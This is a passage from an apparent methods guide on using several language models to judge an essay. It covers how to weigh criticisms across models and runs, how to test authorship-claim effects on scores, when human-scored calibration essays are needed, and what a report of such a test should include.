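The number of models matters more than the number of runs, because ten runs of one model can repeat the same mistake ten times. All three models raise the contradiction, so it deserves attention first, although they could share a misreading. The request for more examples is mostly X's opinion. X may ask for more examples in every essay, which the writer can test by giving X an essay on a different subject that already has plenty.

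Only one run mentions the wrong date, but it takes a minute to look up. Dismissing such points is risky because, in the Singapore results, a majority of lenient judges missed most real errors. How often a point comes up is a reasonable guide to which matters of taste to consider, but a factual claim is right or wrong regardless of how many runs mention it.

A criticism may also appear under one authorship claim and disappear under the other. If a model raises a fault in all five runs with one claim and in none of the five with the other, chance is an unlikely explanation. A four-to-one split is weak evidence, because when a fault appears in five of the ten runs, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time.

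Human-scored texts are needed when the level of the score matters, for example when an essay has to reach a pass mark. In Sunkavalli's study, about 30 human-scored essays gave most of the improvement possible with a simple correction. The human-scored texts should be of the same kind as the essay being judged and scored with the same rubric, and some should fall on each side of the pass mark. Human scores are also worth collecting if the models disagree enough to change a decision. A writer who only wants to find faults to fix can usually do without them.

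Anyone who repeats the test after a revision should score the old and new drafts in the same period, because a provider may change or withdraw a model between the two scorings. Sunkavalli had every judge re-score 12 fixed essays at the start of, during and at the end of data collection, which revealed that one model had become unavailable.

A report of the test should give the model versions, dates, settings, exact wording of the requests, and number of refused or unreadable replies. The results for the invented essay can be reported in a few lines: "Three models gave average scores of 5.9, 7.1 and 7.5 out of 10. Claiming authorship raised the scores by about half a point on average. In most runs, each model's reply included the criticism that the conclusion contradicts the second section. We did not compare the scores with human ones."
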